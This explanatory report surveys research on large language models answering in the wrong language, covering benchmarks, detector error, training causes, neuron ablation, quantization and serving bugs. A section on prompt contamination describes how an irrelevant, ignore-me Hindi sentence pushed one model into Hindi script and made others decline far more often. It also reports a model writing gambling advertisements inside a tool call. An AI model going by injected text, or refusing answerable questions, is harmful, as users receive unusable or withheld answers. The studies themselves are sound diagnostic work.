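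Many people also use Latin letters to type languages that are usually written in another script. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026) examined a chatbot in Nepal whose users mostly wrote romanized Nepali, while the chatbot mostly replied in Devanagari, the standard script. The replies matched the users' language but not their script, and the LCB has no category for that. If the chatbot had replied in romanized Nepali, a script-based check would have counted correct Nepali as an error. Detectors can make the same kind of mistake when they cover only one of a language's scripts. An earlier version of Fedorova and colleagues' detector covered Serbian only in Cyrillic, so it labeled Serbian in Latin letters as Bosnian or Croatian. Half of the "Bosnian" text in one large web collection was actually Serbian.

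For low-resource languages, the detector may be poorly trained. Mukherjee and colleagues used GlotLID to check output in 203 languages, and in long-form writing the five models differed most in the languages with the least available text. But Ortiz Suarez and colleagues note that GlotLID learned many of its rarer languages mainly from religious texts. A modern short story in one of these languages is very different from that training text, so some apparent model failures could be detector errors. Replacing GlotLID with a language model would not help much, since GPT-5 had an F1 accuracy score of 67 out of 100 on African languages, compared with 91 for GlotLID.

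### When real errors are rare

Detector errors matter most when the true error rate is very low, which is what a developer hopes to show. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and 10 of them, or 0.1%, contain text in the wrong language. The detector catches 9 of those 10 but also wrongly flags 1% of the other answers, or about 100. The measured rate is then about 1.09%, roughly eleven times the true rate, and over 90% of the flagged answers contain no language error.

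People who build language collections from the web know that a detector can score well on test data and still mislabel most of the text it collects. Fedorova and colleagues cite an earlier detector with a median F1 of 98% on test data. When its developers used it to collect web text, only 5% of the median collection was in the right language. *What Language is This?* (2026) also notes that misclassified lines can outnumber correct ones when a language is rare.

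Published accuracy figures can make a language detector look more reliable than it is. On 76 languages, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0.1% for GlotLID and 0.5% for a fastText model (not the one in the LCB). Each figure is the chance, averaged over languages, that a line in another language is given one particular wrong label. Each line has 75 possible wrong labels, so even a rate of 0.1% means several mislabelled lines in every hundred. However, the test lines included noisy web text and social media posts, and a chatbot's tidy German is much easier to identify. Testers therefore need error rates measured on text like the model's own.

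Strict scoring, which fails an answer if any line is flagged as the wrong language, amplifies the detector's errors. If a detector mislabels 0.5% of correct lines, independently, a 20-line answer entirely in the right language has a 9.5% chance of failing. Longer answers therefore accumulate more false alarms as well as more real switches.

In principle, a tester who knows the detector's error rates can correct for them:

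true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (1.09% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 0.1%, which is the true rate. But the result is extremely sensitive to errors in the estimated false-alarm rate. If the tester had estimated that rate at 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected figure would be 0.21%, about twice the true rate. An estimate of 1.1% would give a negative number.

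It is safer to have people who know the languages read the flagged answers. In the example, they would read only 109 answers and would find the 100 false alarms. They would not find the one real error that the detector missed, or errors it cannot detect, such as an English word in a German sentence. To estimate how many of those there are, someone also has to read a random sample of the answers that passed.

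## How often do models answer in the wrong language, and when?

How often a model answers in the wrong language depends heavily on the model, the language and the prompt. In 2024, the best models failed the line check of the Language Confusion Benchmark (LCB) on under 1% of answers, and the worst failed it on well over half. Studies of newer models cover many more languages, but they use different tasks and a different language detector, so their figures cannot be compared directly with the 2024 scores.

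### The 2024 scores

Marchisio and colleagues tested twelve chat models. The table gives the line-level pass rate (LPR) for six of them. The last three columns divide the cross-lingual prompts by source. Okapi contains short, machine-generated instructions, and ShareGPT contains opening messages that users sent to ChatGPT. Human annotators wrote the complex prompts for the benchmark.

| Model | Monolingual | Cross-lingual, all | Okapi | ShareGPT | Complex |
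|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0% | 30.3% | 35.0% | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0% | 81.4% | 85.3% | 91.0% | 67.7% |
| Mistral Large | 69.9% | 58.2% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 50.5% |
| Command R | 98.6% | 68.1% | 75.6% | 89.7% | 39.0% |
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 99.3% | 95.4% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 92.4% | 97.4% | 97.6% | 82.1% |

These scores are out of date, and such figures can change within months. Llama 3 passed none of the Korean prompts, and Llama 3.1, released a few months later, passed all of them. Despite that perfect monolingual score, Llama 3.1 passed only 51.5% of the cross-lingual prompts that were written in English and asked for an answer in Korean.

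Most models did worse in the cross-lingual setting, but there were exceptions. Llama 3 passed 23.0% of the prompts written in Hindi and 46.4% of the English prompts that asked for an answer in Hindi. The two sets contain different requests, but naming the language may have partly offset the model's strong tendency to answer in English.

### Which prompts cause more errors

GPT-4o failed about 2.5% of the simpler cross-lingual prompts and 17.9% of the complex ones. One complex prompt contains an English text, with instructions to extract the statistical techniques it mentions, write five fill-in-the-blank questions, and summarize the text in 100 words. The prompt ends with "Reply in Turkish." An answer may legitimately include some English, such as a sentence taken from the text, but the line check would still fail it. The benchmark also has no complex monolingual prompts, so it doesn't test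 whether an equally complicated request written in Turkish would cause as many errors.

Complex prompts are also longer, with a median of 159 words against 15 for Okapi and 18 for ShareGPT. To test whether length explained the lower pass rates, Marchisio and colleagues sorted the complex prompts into three equal groups by length and found no clear pattern. Command R passed 42.7% of the shortest prompts, 28.1% of the middle group and 38.0% of the longest. Even the shortest group, with at most 65 words per prompt, had lower pass rates than the simpler collections, which suggests that complexity matters more than length.

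GPT-4 fits this explanation less well. It passed 89.3% of the shortest complex prompts but about 72% in each of the two longer groups. Length may have affected GPT-4's results, or the longer prompts may have been more complicated. Marchisio and colleagues inferred the effect of complexity by ruling out length, without measuring complexity.

Pass rates also depended on where the language instruction appeared. Command R passed 86.7% of the prompts with the instruction at the start, 85.1% with it at the end, and 69.0% with it inside the request. GPT-4, a stronger model, dropped much less, passing 93.0%, 95.0% and 91.7%, respectively.

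### Five models and 203 languages

The newest models with results here are OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 397B. Mukherjee and colleagues published these results in May 2026. Newer models have come out since and may perform differently.

The researchers gave the models four kinds of short task in 203 languages, using machine-translated prompts. The models wrote stories of four to six sentences, held conversations with a language learner, translated to and from English, and wrote Python code from a description. In 141 of the languages, they also wrote longer pieces, such as an email asking a former professor for career advice. The researchers then used the detector GlotLID to check the language of all the outputs except the code.

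Most of the stories and conversations were in the requested language, and the five models had similar scores. Their scores differed more on the longer pieces. Mukherjee and colleagues grouped the languages into six classes by the amount of data available, from class 0 (least) to class 5 (most). All five models scored almost perfectly in class 5 and had similar scores in classes 2 to 4. The table gives the share of longer pieces in the requested language for the two lowest classes.

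| Model | Class 0 (14 languages) | Class 1 (68 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.8% | 90.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 76.5% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.9% | 88.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Of the five models, GPT-5.4 had the best translation scores in both directions but the second-lowest score in class 0. General skill with languages therefore does not guarantee that a model will use the one requested. Some smaller models scored far lower in class 0, with Llama 3.2 1B at 49% and Qwen 2.5 3B at 21%.

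Part of the shortfall comes from detector errors. When the team ran GlotLID on reference texts in known languages, it correctly labeled 90.0% of the class 0 texts and 88.5% of the class 1 texts. If it were equally accurate on the models' writing, a model that never used the wrong language would score only about 90%. Gemini and Claude would then be close to the highest possible score in class 0, and GPT-5.4's 73.9% would correspond to a true rate of about 82%. This correction is rough, because the reference texts were not written by models and class 0 had only 140 of them. The differences between models are more reliable than the scores, because the same detector was used for all five.

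The machine-translated prompts are another source of error. In one prompt that the paper labels as Acehnese, a language of northern Sumatra, the instructions are in Indonesian and only the sentence to be translated is in Acehnese. But translation quality explains only a little of the variation. In the two lowest classes, the correlation between estimated prompt quality and success on the short tasks was never above 0.34. The prompts for the longer pieces seem to have been well translated, since translating them back into English produced text very close to the original.

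The models made mistakes far more often than they refused. On the short tasks they typically attempted more than 94% of requests, and only Llama and Qwen regularly declined to write stories. But many attempts were poor. For example, GPT-5.4's translations from English scored 35.4 out of 100 on chrF++, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation.

### Lists of supported languages

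Mukherjee and colleagues asked models which languages they supported, using twenty wordings of the question. The models' answers were a poor guide to what they could do. The table shows how many languages each model listed and how many of those GlotLID confirmed from a sample sentence.

| Model | On at least one list | On at least one list, confirmed | On all twenty lists, confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
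| GPT-5.4 | 187 | 134 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 187 | 140 | 33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 183 | 134 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 41 | 35 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18 | 17 | 9 |

Gemini listed only 18 languages across all twenty wordings, yet it did best on longer pieces in class 0. A short list therefore does not mean that a model can write only those languages. If a developer wants to restrict a product to certain languages, leaving the others off the list does not stop the model from writing them.

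Mukherjee and colleagues also give examples in which a model denied knowing a language and then used it, though some of these are weaker than they look. Claude answered "No" when asked whether it could write or speak Acehnese, then translated an Acehnese sentence into English, but many people can read a language they cannot write or speak. GPT-5.4 appeared to deny knowing Tagalog, but the question used a database code in place of the language's name: "Can you write or speak Q34057?" The variation across the twenty lists is better evidence of inconsistency because it does not depend on interpreting a single answer.

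In another test, the team asked each model to identify the languages of short texts, using only languages that GlotLID had confirmed for that model. GPT-5.4 answered that it could write or speak 99.5% of these languages but gave the right code for only 58.3% of the texts. The team asked for a two-letter code, which some of the languages do not have, so part of the gap may come from the answer format.

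### Agents that use different languages

Using the wrong language can also cause problems when the output goes to another model. In some systems, several agents, each a copy of a language model with its own role, discuss a problem and agree on an answer. Mukherjee and colleagues had seven agents, with roles such as economist, doctor and lawyer, answer exam questions from a revised version of MMLU, a standard test of knowledge. The agents got 75.0% right when they all worked in English, and 67.5% when each was made to use a different language.

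In this system, the agents score one another's first answers, and the scores determine which agents take part in the next round. The agents using Quechua and isiZulu got much lower scores from nearly all the others, whatever the subject. Greek-speaking and Turkish-speaking agents also rated each other about one standard deviation lower than they rated agents using western European languages. Mukherjee and colleagues call these patterns anecdotal and note that the answers in some languages may really have been worse.

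The agents may have been less accurate because they misunderstood one another or because each was worse at the questions in its assigned language, and the experiment does not separate these causes. It also does not measure how often agents switch languages by themselves, since the researchers assigned the languages. It does suggest that a switch could affect the result of a task even if the final answer is in the expected language.

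### An irrelevant sentence in Hindi

Foreign text in a prompt can cause a switch even when it has nothing to do with the request. In the Hindi experiment described earlier, from *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (October 2026), each English trivia question followed a Hindi sentence stating that it was unrelated and asking the model to ignore it. Llama-3.1-8B still used Hindi script in 291 of its 500 answers (58.2%), compared with at most 1.2% for each of the other four models. All five models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by current standards, with no more than 8 billion parameters each.

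The study counted any answer with at least one character of Hindi script. About a quarter of Llama's 291 answers still matched an accepted answer, so some were probably only partly in Hindi script.

Exact-match scoring initially made the effect on factual accuracy look much worse than it was. This method compares each answer with a list of accepted ones, so a correct answer of "Colombia" counted as wrong if the model wrote it in Hindi script. Any answer that was neither accepted nor an admission of ignorance counted as a hallucination, a confident factual error. By this measure, Llama's hallucination rate rose from 0.416 without the Hindi sentence to 0.710 with it.

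The researchers then reviewed all 291 answers by hand. In 148 cases, Llama had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence, but with it answered in Hindi script and was marked wrong. In 120 of these cases, the Hindi-script answer was correct. Excluding them lowers the error count from 355 to 235, a rate of 0.470.

The real rise in factual errors was therefore 5.4 percentage points, not 29.4. With the same correction, accuracy fell by 5 points, from 51.8% to 46.8%, rather than the 29 points measured by exact matching. A correct answer in Hindi script is still of little use to someone who cannot read it, but it is not a factual error.

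A similar sentence in Chinese produced no Chinese script in Llama's answers. The study also tried Spanish, but it checked only for Hindi and Chinese characters, so it could not have detected Spanish answers. Repeating the Hindi sentence three times made little difference.

The other models mostly responded by declining to answer more often. With the Hindi sentence, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of "I don't know" and similar replies rose from 35.2% to 73.0%. An irrelevant English paragraph raised it to 99.8%, so the increase was not specific to foreign text.

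The researchers also gave the models a multiple-choice test and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the letters A to D. The models wrote no text, so they could not switch languages. A model can therefore do well on multiple-choice tests, even with foreign text in the prompt, and still have serious language confusion in its written answers.

Products that search the web or a company's documents often insert the passages they find into the prompt, seldom with an instruction to ignore them. Some of these passages may be in another language. The experiment does not show whether current models would switch languages in those products, but it gives developers a reason to include foreign-language passages in their tests.

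### The estimate of 40 million answers a day

None of these studies measured how often people get an answer in the wrong language in everyday use. Mukherjee and colleagues' estimate of over 40 million such answers a day assumes that 2% of ChatGPT's two billion daily queries fail, based on the upper end of the 96 to 98% success rate they quote for GPT-4o.

The result depends heavily on the benchmark score used. GPT-4o's monolingual average would give 22 million failures a day if applied to all traffic, and its cross-lingual average would give 152 million. The scores for the simpler cross-lingual prompts are closest to the quoted range, but those prompts ask in English for an answer in another language, and such requests are probably a small part of what people send to ChatGPT.

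A better estimate would treat each kind of query separately. Suppose that half of the two billion queries are in languages other than English and should be answered in the same language, that 1% are English requests for an answer in another language, and that the rest involve only English. GPT-4o failed about 1.2% of the benchmark's non-English monolingual prompts, 7.6% of the cross-lingual ones, and none of the English ones. That gives about 13 million failures a day. If only a fifth of queries were in other languages, the total would be about 6 million. These shares are invented, but they show that the earlier estimate could easily be several times too high.

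Even these lower figures are uncertain. Many of the failures would be answers with only one line in the wrong language, and others would be detector errors. But the benchmark stops after 100 tokens, so it misses any later switch. ChatGPT has also moved to newer models since GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. A few million wrong-language answers a day would be plausible, but a reliable figure would require a sample of real conversations.

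### Reports from users and developers

Users have reported language confusion in several commercial models:

- In *Issue with weird characters appearing*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user wrote that Gemini 2.5 occasionally picked a random language despite an explicit instruction to answer in English. The user had asked for structured output, which means an answer in a fixed data format.
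- In *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, a developer described a fault in GPT-5.2 when it was supposed to make a tool call, a request to run an outside program. Next to the name of the program, the model wrote advertisements for gambling websites in Chinese and some Thai.
- AI Productivity, a website that lists problems with ChatGPT, reported that from March 2026 GPT-5.4 was inserting the Arabic word for "inside" into English prose and code. This is a second-hand account and weaker evidence than a developer's logs.
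- A user complained in *Observed Behavioral Patterns in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 Affecting Creative Workflows* that the two models often put English phrases into Chinese answers.

Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* described an older incident, from February 2024, that was more of a general breakdown. ChatGPT's answers switched between languages, but they also contained random words and endless repetition.

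These reports cannot be used to estimate a rate, because people post about strange answers and not ordinary ones. They do point to gaps in the measurements. The LCB excludes requests for code and data formats, yet three of the reports involve code, structured output or tool calls. In those three, the model inserted other languages where English was expected, whereas GPT-4o made no line-level errors on the LCB's English prompts.

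Anthropic reported in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that versions preceding the released model sometimes answered in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or other languages when the prompts were entirely in English. It did not say how often this happened.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wrote in English that they were drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room, and added "I feel like dying". An early version of the model replied in Russian, apparently because it guessed the user's native language, although the user had not mentioned Russia or Russian. If the guess was wrong, someone who may have been in danger got a reply they could not read. Testing replies to people in distress only in English would not have covered this case.

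## Why do models switch language?

A model may switch language because of the random step that picks each token, its training data, its internal computation, or the software that runs it. Several of these can contribute to the same error. For instance, training may make English tokens too likely, and the random step may then pick one. The evidence is strongest for training data, because researchers have changed the data and measured the effect, and weakest for faults in the software that runs the model.

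### Sampling

A model can output a wrong-language token whenever one is among the sampler's candidates. Marchisio and colleagues use the term "confusion point" for the position where the wrong language begins.

To find out what happens at these points, they had Command R answer 15 Chinese prompts with 100 tokens each, giving 1,500 positions. English appeared in five answers, at nine confusion points. At every position they calculated the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability and higher when several tokens are about equally likely. The entropy averaged 1.228 at the confusion points and 0.356 everywhere else.

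The model also had more candidate tokens at confusion points. Command R used nucleus sampling, which keeps only the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set share, here 75%. This group, the nucleus, averaged 3.56 tokens at confusion points and 1.61 elsewhere.

In an invented example from the same paper, a model has written "the quick brown" and has five candidates for the next token.

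| Candidate | Probability | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| fox | 36.5% | 41.8% |
| dog | 21.0% | 24.1% |
| cube | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| 狐狸 (Chinese for "fox") | 14.1% | 16.2% |
| after | 12.8% | 0% |

The first three candidates add up to 73.1%, short of 75%, so the sampler also keeps the Chinese word. It then drops "after" and scales up the other four probabilities to total 100%, which gives the Chinese word about a one-in-six chance. If "fox" had a probability of 80% instead, it would be the only word in the nucleus, and the sampler could never pick the Chinese word, even if that word's probability were still 14%.

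Away from the confusion points, the answers that switched language had an average entropy of 0.337, slightly lower than the 0.365 of the answers that stayed in Chinese. The risk of switching therefore seems to lie in particular positions rather than in answers that are uncertain throughout.

Nine confusion points from one model in one language are a very small sample, and part of the result is true almost by definition. When the nucleus holds only one token, the sampler must pick it, so a random slip can happen only where there are several candidates, and those positions have higher entropy anyway. The number of equally uncertain positions that passed without a switch would be more informative, but the published averages do not show it.

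Random choice also cannot explain errors in which the wrong language is the most likely one. Command R still failed between a quarter and a third of the benchmark's cross-lingual prompts when it always chose the most likely token. An explanation of those failures has to account for why the wrong language had such a high probability.

### Training data

A base model has been pretrained but not instruction-tuned. Marchisio and colleagues expected base models to switch languages sometimes, because web text contains translations and foreign words. They compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions on monolingual prompts in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese. The table gives the average line-level pass rate (LPR).

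| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7% | 12.1% |
| Command R | 85.9% | 99.6% |
| Command R+ | 78.4% | 99.2% |

Instruction tuning nearly eliminated language confusion in Cohere's two models but caused it in Meta's. Llama 2's rate of answering in the correct language fell from 100% to 0% in Korean, but by only about two points in Spanish. Among the base models, the more capable Llama 3 and Command R+ did worse than Llama 2 and Command R.

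Marchisio and colleagues infer that Meta's tuning examples were mostly English. That fits the pattern, but the two companies' methods presumably differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot show whether the language of the examples caused the difference.

A controlled test compared two copies of Command R's base version, one tuned only on English examples and the other on a mixture of 90% English and 10% other languages. Most of the non-English examples were machine-translated. Each copy then went through preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the better one. Half of the second copy's preference data was multilingual. The word-level pass rate (WPR) here covers only languages that do not use the Latin alphabet.

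| Version | Monolingual LPR | Monolingual WPR | Cross-lingual LPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.2% | 98.7% | 1.1% |
| English-only instruction tuning | 77.8% | 96.2% | 78.3% |
| The same, plus English-only preference tuning | 74.3% | 90.9% | 85.7% |
| Instruction tuning with 10% multilingual data | 98.3% | 95.5% | 78.2% |
| The same, plus 50% multilingual preference tuning | 98.9% | 93.4% | 89.4% |

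On monolingual prompts, the copy of the model tuned only on English showed more line-level confusion than before, while adding a small share of multilingual data to the tuning of a second copy almost removed it. This is the strongest evidence for any of the causes, because both copies started from the same model. However, the experiment tested only one model and one data mixture, and the added examples meant that the second copy trained on somewhat more data. The earlier results with mT5 are consistent with this finding.

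English-only tuning cut the pass rate for Arabic from 94.9% to 54.1% and for Japanese from 93.9% to 67.7%, but raised it for Italian from 74.0% to 96.0% and for Chinese from 68.1% to 82.0%. The base model often translated a non-English request instead of answering it. English examples can presumably teach a model to answer requests in general, and in some languages that benefit may have outweighed the added tendency to answer in English.

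The cross-lingual results are another reason not to attribute all language confusion to English data. The base model almost never answered in the requested language, with a pass rate of 1.1%. English-only tuning raised the rate to 78.3%, and the multilingual mixture did no better. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that the model mainly had to learn to follow English instructions such as "Reply in French".

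Multilingual data also did not prevent stray words. All four tuned versions had a lower WPR than the base model, and preference tuning lowered it further in each case. Marchisio and colleagues point to other research in which preference tuning made even the preferred answers less likely. That might leave more probability for stray tokens, but they did not test this explanation.

Instruction and preference tuning affect language switching, and reinforcement learning rewards can also influence the language a model reasons in.

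### Inside the network

Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, tried to find out which calculations inside a model make it switch language. They studied an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B that passed the line check on only 36.5% of the benchmark's monolingual prompts, mostly because it switched to English. A version further tuned on multilingual conversations passed on 96.8%, which is more evidence that training data matters. The researchers could also compare this version, which rarely switched, with the first.

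A language model consists of a stack of layers. At each position in the text, it holds a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and each layer adds something to that list:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text. In this model, the feed-forward part of each layer consists of 14,336 small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by its activation, a number that depends on the text so far, and adds the result to the hidden state. The model turns the hidden state into probabilities for the next token only after the last layer.

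#### Tracing the switch through the layers

A tool called TunedLens applies that last conversion after every layer to estimate which tokens the model would favor if it stopped there. Nie and colleagues used it on answers in Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Turkish. At each layer, they took the ten most likely tokens, identified their languages with fastText, and added up the probabilities for English and for the expected language. They did this for answers that stayed in the expected language and for answers that switched, where they examined the position just before the confusion point.

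English tokens dominated the early and middle layers in both groups of answers, even when the model went on to write good Arabic. In the last few layers, tokens from the expected language overtook English in the answers that stayed in that language, but not in those that switched.

The final layer had to differ between the groups because the researchers had sorted the answers by what the model wrote, so the useful finding is that the groups looked similar until late in the network. The language labels are also rough, because fastText had to identify the language of single tokens.

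#### Replacing one token

Nie and colleagues next tested whether confusion points affect the rest of the answer. When an answer switched language, they replaced the token at the confusion point with the one the multilingual version produced for the same prompt. The average pass rate rose from 36.5% to 68.9%, so changing a single token fixed roughly half of the failed answers. Italian rose from 34% to 86% and Vietnamese from 11% to 62%, but Turkish only from 33% to 50%.

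This suggests that once a model switches language, its own output often keeps it there, as in the old translation systems. Errors would then tend to cluster in a few answers. But the replacement token also came from a better-tuned model, so it may have improved the answer in ways unrelated to language. A control using an arbitrary token in the right language would show how large that effect was.

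#### Switching off neurons

To find the neurons involved, Nie and colleagues scored each one by how much it raised the probability of the wrong-language token, w:

score = log p(w, with the neuron's contribution) − log p(w, without it)

For example, if adding a neuron's contribution raises the probability of an English token from 10% to 20%, the neuron's score is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The researchers kept the 300 highest-scoring neurons for each confusion point and found most of them in the final layers. In the multilingual version of the model, most of these neurons had much lower scores on the same prompts.

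The scoring method probably exaggerates this concentration, because it measures a neuron's direct effect on the output probabilities. Neurons in early layers work mostly by changing what later layers do, so they could be important and still score low.

The researchers then set the activations of 100 neurons to zero while the model generated text, choosing the neurons in three ways. The table gives the share of lines in the expected language, averaged over 14 languages other than English.

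| Neurons switched off | Lines in the expected language |
|---|---|
| None | 35.7% |
| The 100 that most often ranked among the top 300 | 35.8% |
| The 100 with the highest total scores | 67.1% |
| The 100 whose scores fell most after multilingual tuning | 77.8% |

The first selection had almost no effect, so switching off a hundred prominent neurons is not enough. The last selection worked best, probably because it left alone the neurons that both versions of the model need. It also worked on prompts from a different source than those used to choose the neurons, raising the share of correct lines from 39.9% to 74.3%.

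The multilingually tuned model wrote about 98% of its lines in the expected language. The edited model came within five percentage points of it in only three of the 14 languages (Chinese, Italian and Portuguese), and it reached 40.3% in Korean. These figures do not support Nie and colleagues' description of the edited model as on par with multilingual tuning for most languages.

The edit reduced average accuracy only slightly, from 98.4% to 98.2% on a sentiment test and from 46.4% to 44.9% on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The XNLI drop was larger in some languages. Accuracy fell from 46% to 37% in Vietnamese and from 37% to 30% in Russian, which is below the one-third expected from random guessing.

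Disabling these neurons changed the language of the answers, so they help cause the switches. The finding applies only to the monolingual setting in one small model that tends to fall back on English. It provides little evidence about why a model would switch from English to another language.

#### Whether later work agrees

Later studies of other models broadly support the importance of the last layers. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) examined Llama 3.1, Mistral Nemo and Aya Expanse and found that neurons specific to one language were mostly in later layers, whereas an earlier study of older models had found them in both early and late layers. As in Llama 3 8B, English tokens became likely early on, and tokens in the expected language became much more likely only at the very end. However, the study looked at how models normally write in a language, not at where they go wrong.

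*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work internally, groups Nie and colleagues' study with related work on multilingual errors. One of those related studies traced a different error, in which models give inconsistent facts in different languages, to the same late changeover. Nie and Schütze also co-wrote that study, so its support is not fully independent.

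A failure to switch languages in the last layers may begin in earlier ones. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, late layers use information about language identity from early layers. If that information is missing or wrong, the last layers could fail to switch to the correct language even if they work properly. The review also describes experiments in which researchers altered features in the late layers to make a model answer in another language, regardless of the prompt's language. Late layers can therefore control the output language, but some errors may still begin earlier.

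The list of neurons known to be involved in language switching is probably also incomplete. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) selected neurons by the full range of their activations, including negative ones, and found that some of those selected from the negative range contribute to language switching.

### Quantization

The company that runs a model may quantize it after training, which means storing its weights at lower precision, usually to save memory and money. A 16-bit weight may be rounded to 8 or 4 bits, and a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. The rounding slightly changes the probability of every token, so it could change the language of an answer.

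Marchisio and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model. Rounding its weights to 8 bits did no harm. At 4 bits, the average monolingual LPR fell from 99.3% to 98.8%, which they describe as a negative effect. But most of the drop came from Indonesian, which fell from 97% to 91%, and the drop disappeared when they ran the test five times. The averages were then 99.3% at 16 bits and 99.4% at 4 bits, and Indonesian scored slightly higher at 4 bits.

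The repeated runs do show a small effect in the cross-lingual setting. The original model passed between 90.8% and 91.2% of the prompts in every run, while the 4-bit version passed between 90.0% and 90.2%. Users would hardly notice a loss of about one percentage point, but it could matter to a developer who has promised a very low error rate.

Shafique and Marchisio found much larger changes in small reasoning models, but they measured the language of the reasoning trace, not the answer. They gave the models math problems in eight languages, told them to think and answer in the language of the problem, and tried three methods of rounding weights to 4 bits (GPTQ, AWQ and AutoRound). The table shows the average changes in percentage points.

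| Model | Method | Change in correct answers | Change in traces in the requested language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GPTQ | −3.4 | −5.4 |
| | AWQ | −2.5 | −3.8 |
| | AutoRound | −0.8 | −6.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | GPTQ | −2.3 | +4.3 |
| | AWQ | −2.4 | +2.0 |
| | AutoRound | −1.1 | −0.2 |

Accuracy and use of the requested language did not rise and fall together. AutoRound best preserved the DeepSeek model's accuracy but was the worst at preserving its use of the requested language. GPTQ made OLMo less accurate but more likely to reason in the requested language. In a smaller DeepSeek model, with 1.5 billion parameters, all three methods increased the share of traces in the requested language.

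Single languages account for much of these averages. After GPTQ, the share of OLMo's traces in the requested language rose from 11.3% to 44.2% for Chinese, but the average change over the other seven languages was only about 0.2 points. In the DeepSeek model, the share for Russian fell from 88.9% to 61.4% after GPTQ and to 63.5% after AutoRound, but only to 86.6% after AWQ. These changes are far larger than the variation between repeated runs. After AutoRound, the model reasoned in Russian much less often but solved slightly more of the Russian problems, 40.2% instead of 37.6%.

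Nobody knows why rounding has such uneven effects. In those languages, a small change in probabilities at the start of a trace may be enough to change the language of the rest. The self-sustaining switches in Llama 3 8B make this explanation plausible, but it is untested on the rounded models.

The two studies are compatible because one measured answers from a large model and the other measured reasoning from small ones. Together, they give developers good reason to test the version that users will get. Safety results for the 16-bit model may not carry over to a 4-bit copy, and a copy that is just as accurate may still use some languages more or less often.

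### Serving faults

Bugs in the software that runs a model can make its answers worse even when the weights are right. Anthropic's incident report *Model output quality* (2025) describes bugs that degraded some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 for about a month. Another affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 for about ten days, and Anthropic later found that it had also affected Claude Opus 3. Anthropic's engineering blog lists a technical report on three such bugs, which the company says "intermittently degraded responses".

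The incident report mentions only lower quality, not text in the wrong language. It is good evidence that faults outside the model's training can make answers worse, but not that such faults cause language confusion. In principle they could, because a bug in the step that ranks or picks tokens might select one from any language in the shared vocabulary, including languages to which the model had given a very low probability.

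Users' reports of strange answers are hard to interpret because the output alone doesn't show the cause. When GPT-5.2 wrote Chinese gambling advertisements in a tool call, for instance, the cause could have been its training data, an unlucky random choice or a software fault. A developer with access to the system could narrow down the cause by saving the token probabilities along with the answer. If the wrong-language token had a high probability, the serving software might still have miscalculated it, so the developer would next run the same weights and prompt on a separate installation known to work correctly. If the token had almost no probability and the sampler picked it anyway, the developer would check the sampling software first.

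## Why do reasoning models think in one language and answer in another?

In an example from Shafique and Marchisio, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking received an arithmetic problem in Arabic, solved it in English, and answered in Arabic. The main cause of this mismatch seems to be training that rewards correct answers but does little or nothing to control the language of the reasoning. If a model solves more problems when it reasons in English, such training makes English reasoning more common.

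### Separate scores for the trace and the answer

Shafique and Marchisio's two scores are thinking-language consistency (TC) and answer-language consistency (AC):

TC = traces detected as being in the requested language ÷ all traces

AC = final answers detected as being in the requested language ÷ all final answers

The duck-egg response fails on TC and passes on AC. Neither score depends on whether the answer is correct.

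Both scores can miss language mixing because they give a whole text one label. *AdaMame* (2026), which presents a training method for multilingual reasoning, shows that a trace can switch languages heavily and still get a perfect score for its main language. In a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, 56.7% of traces contained more than one language. After training with M-Thinker, a method whose reward includes language consistency, the figure was as high as 82.0%. These rates come from the Lingua detector, whose mistakes may have inflated them.

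Reasoning traces usually match the language of the prompt less often than answers do. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) describes earlier results from 18 languages, in which general-purpose models answered in the prompt's language more than 95% of the time. Reasoning models used the prompt's language much less often, especially in their traces.

### Harder problems, less consistency

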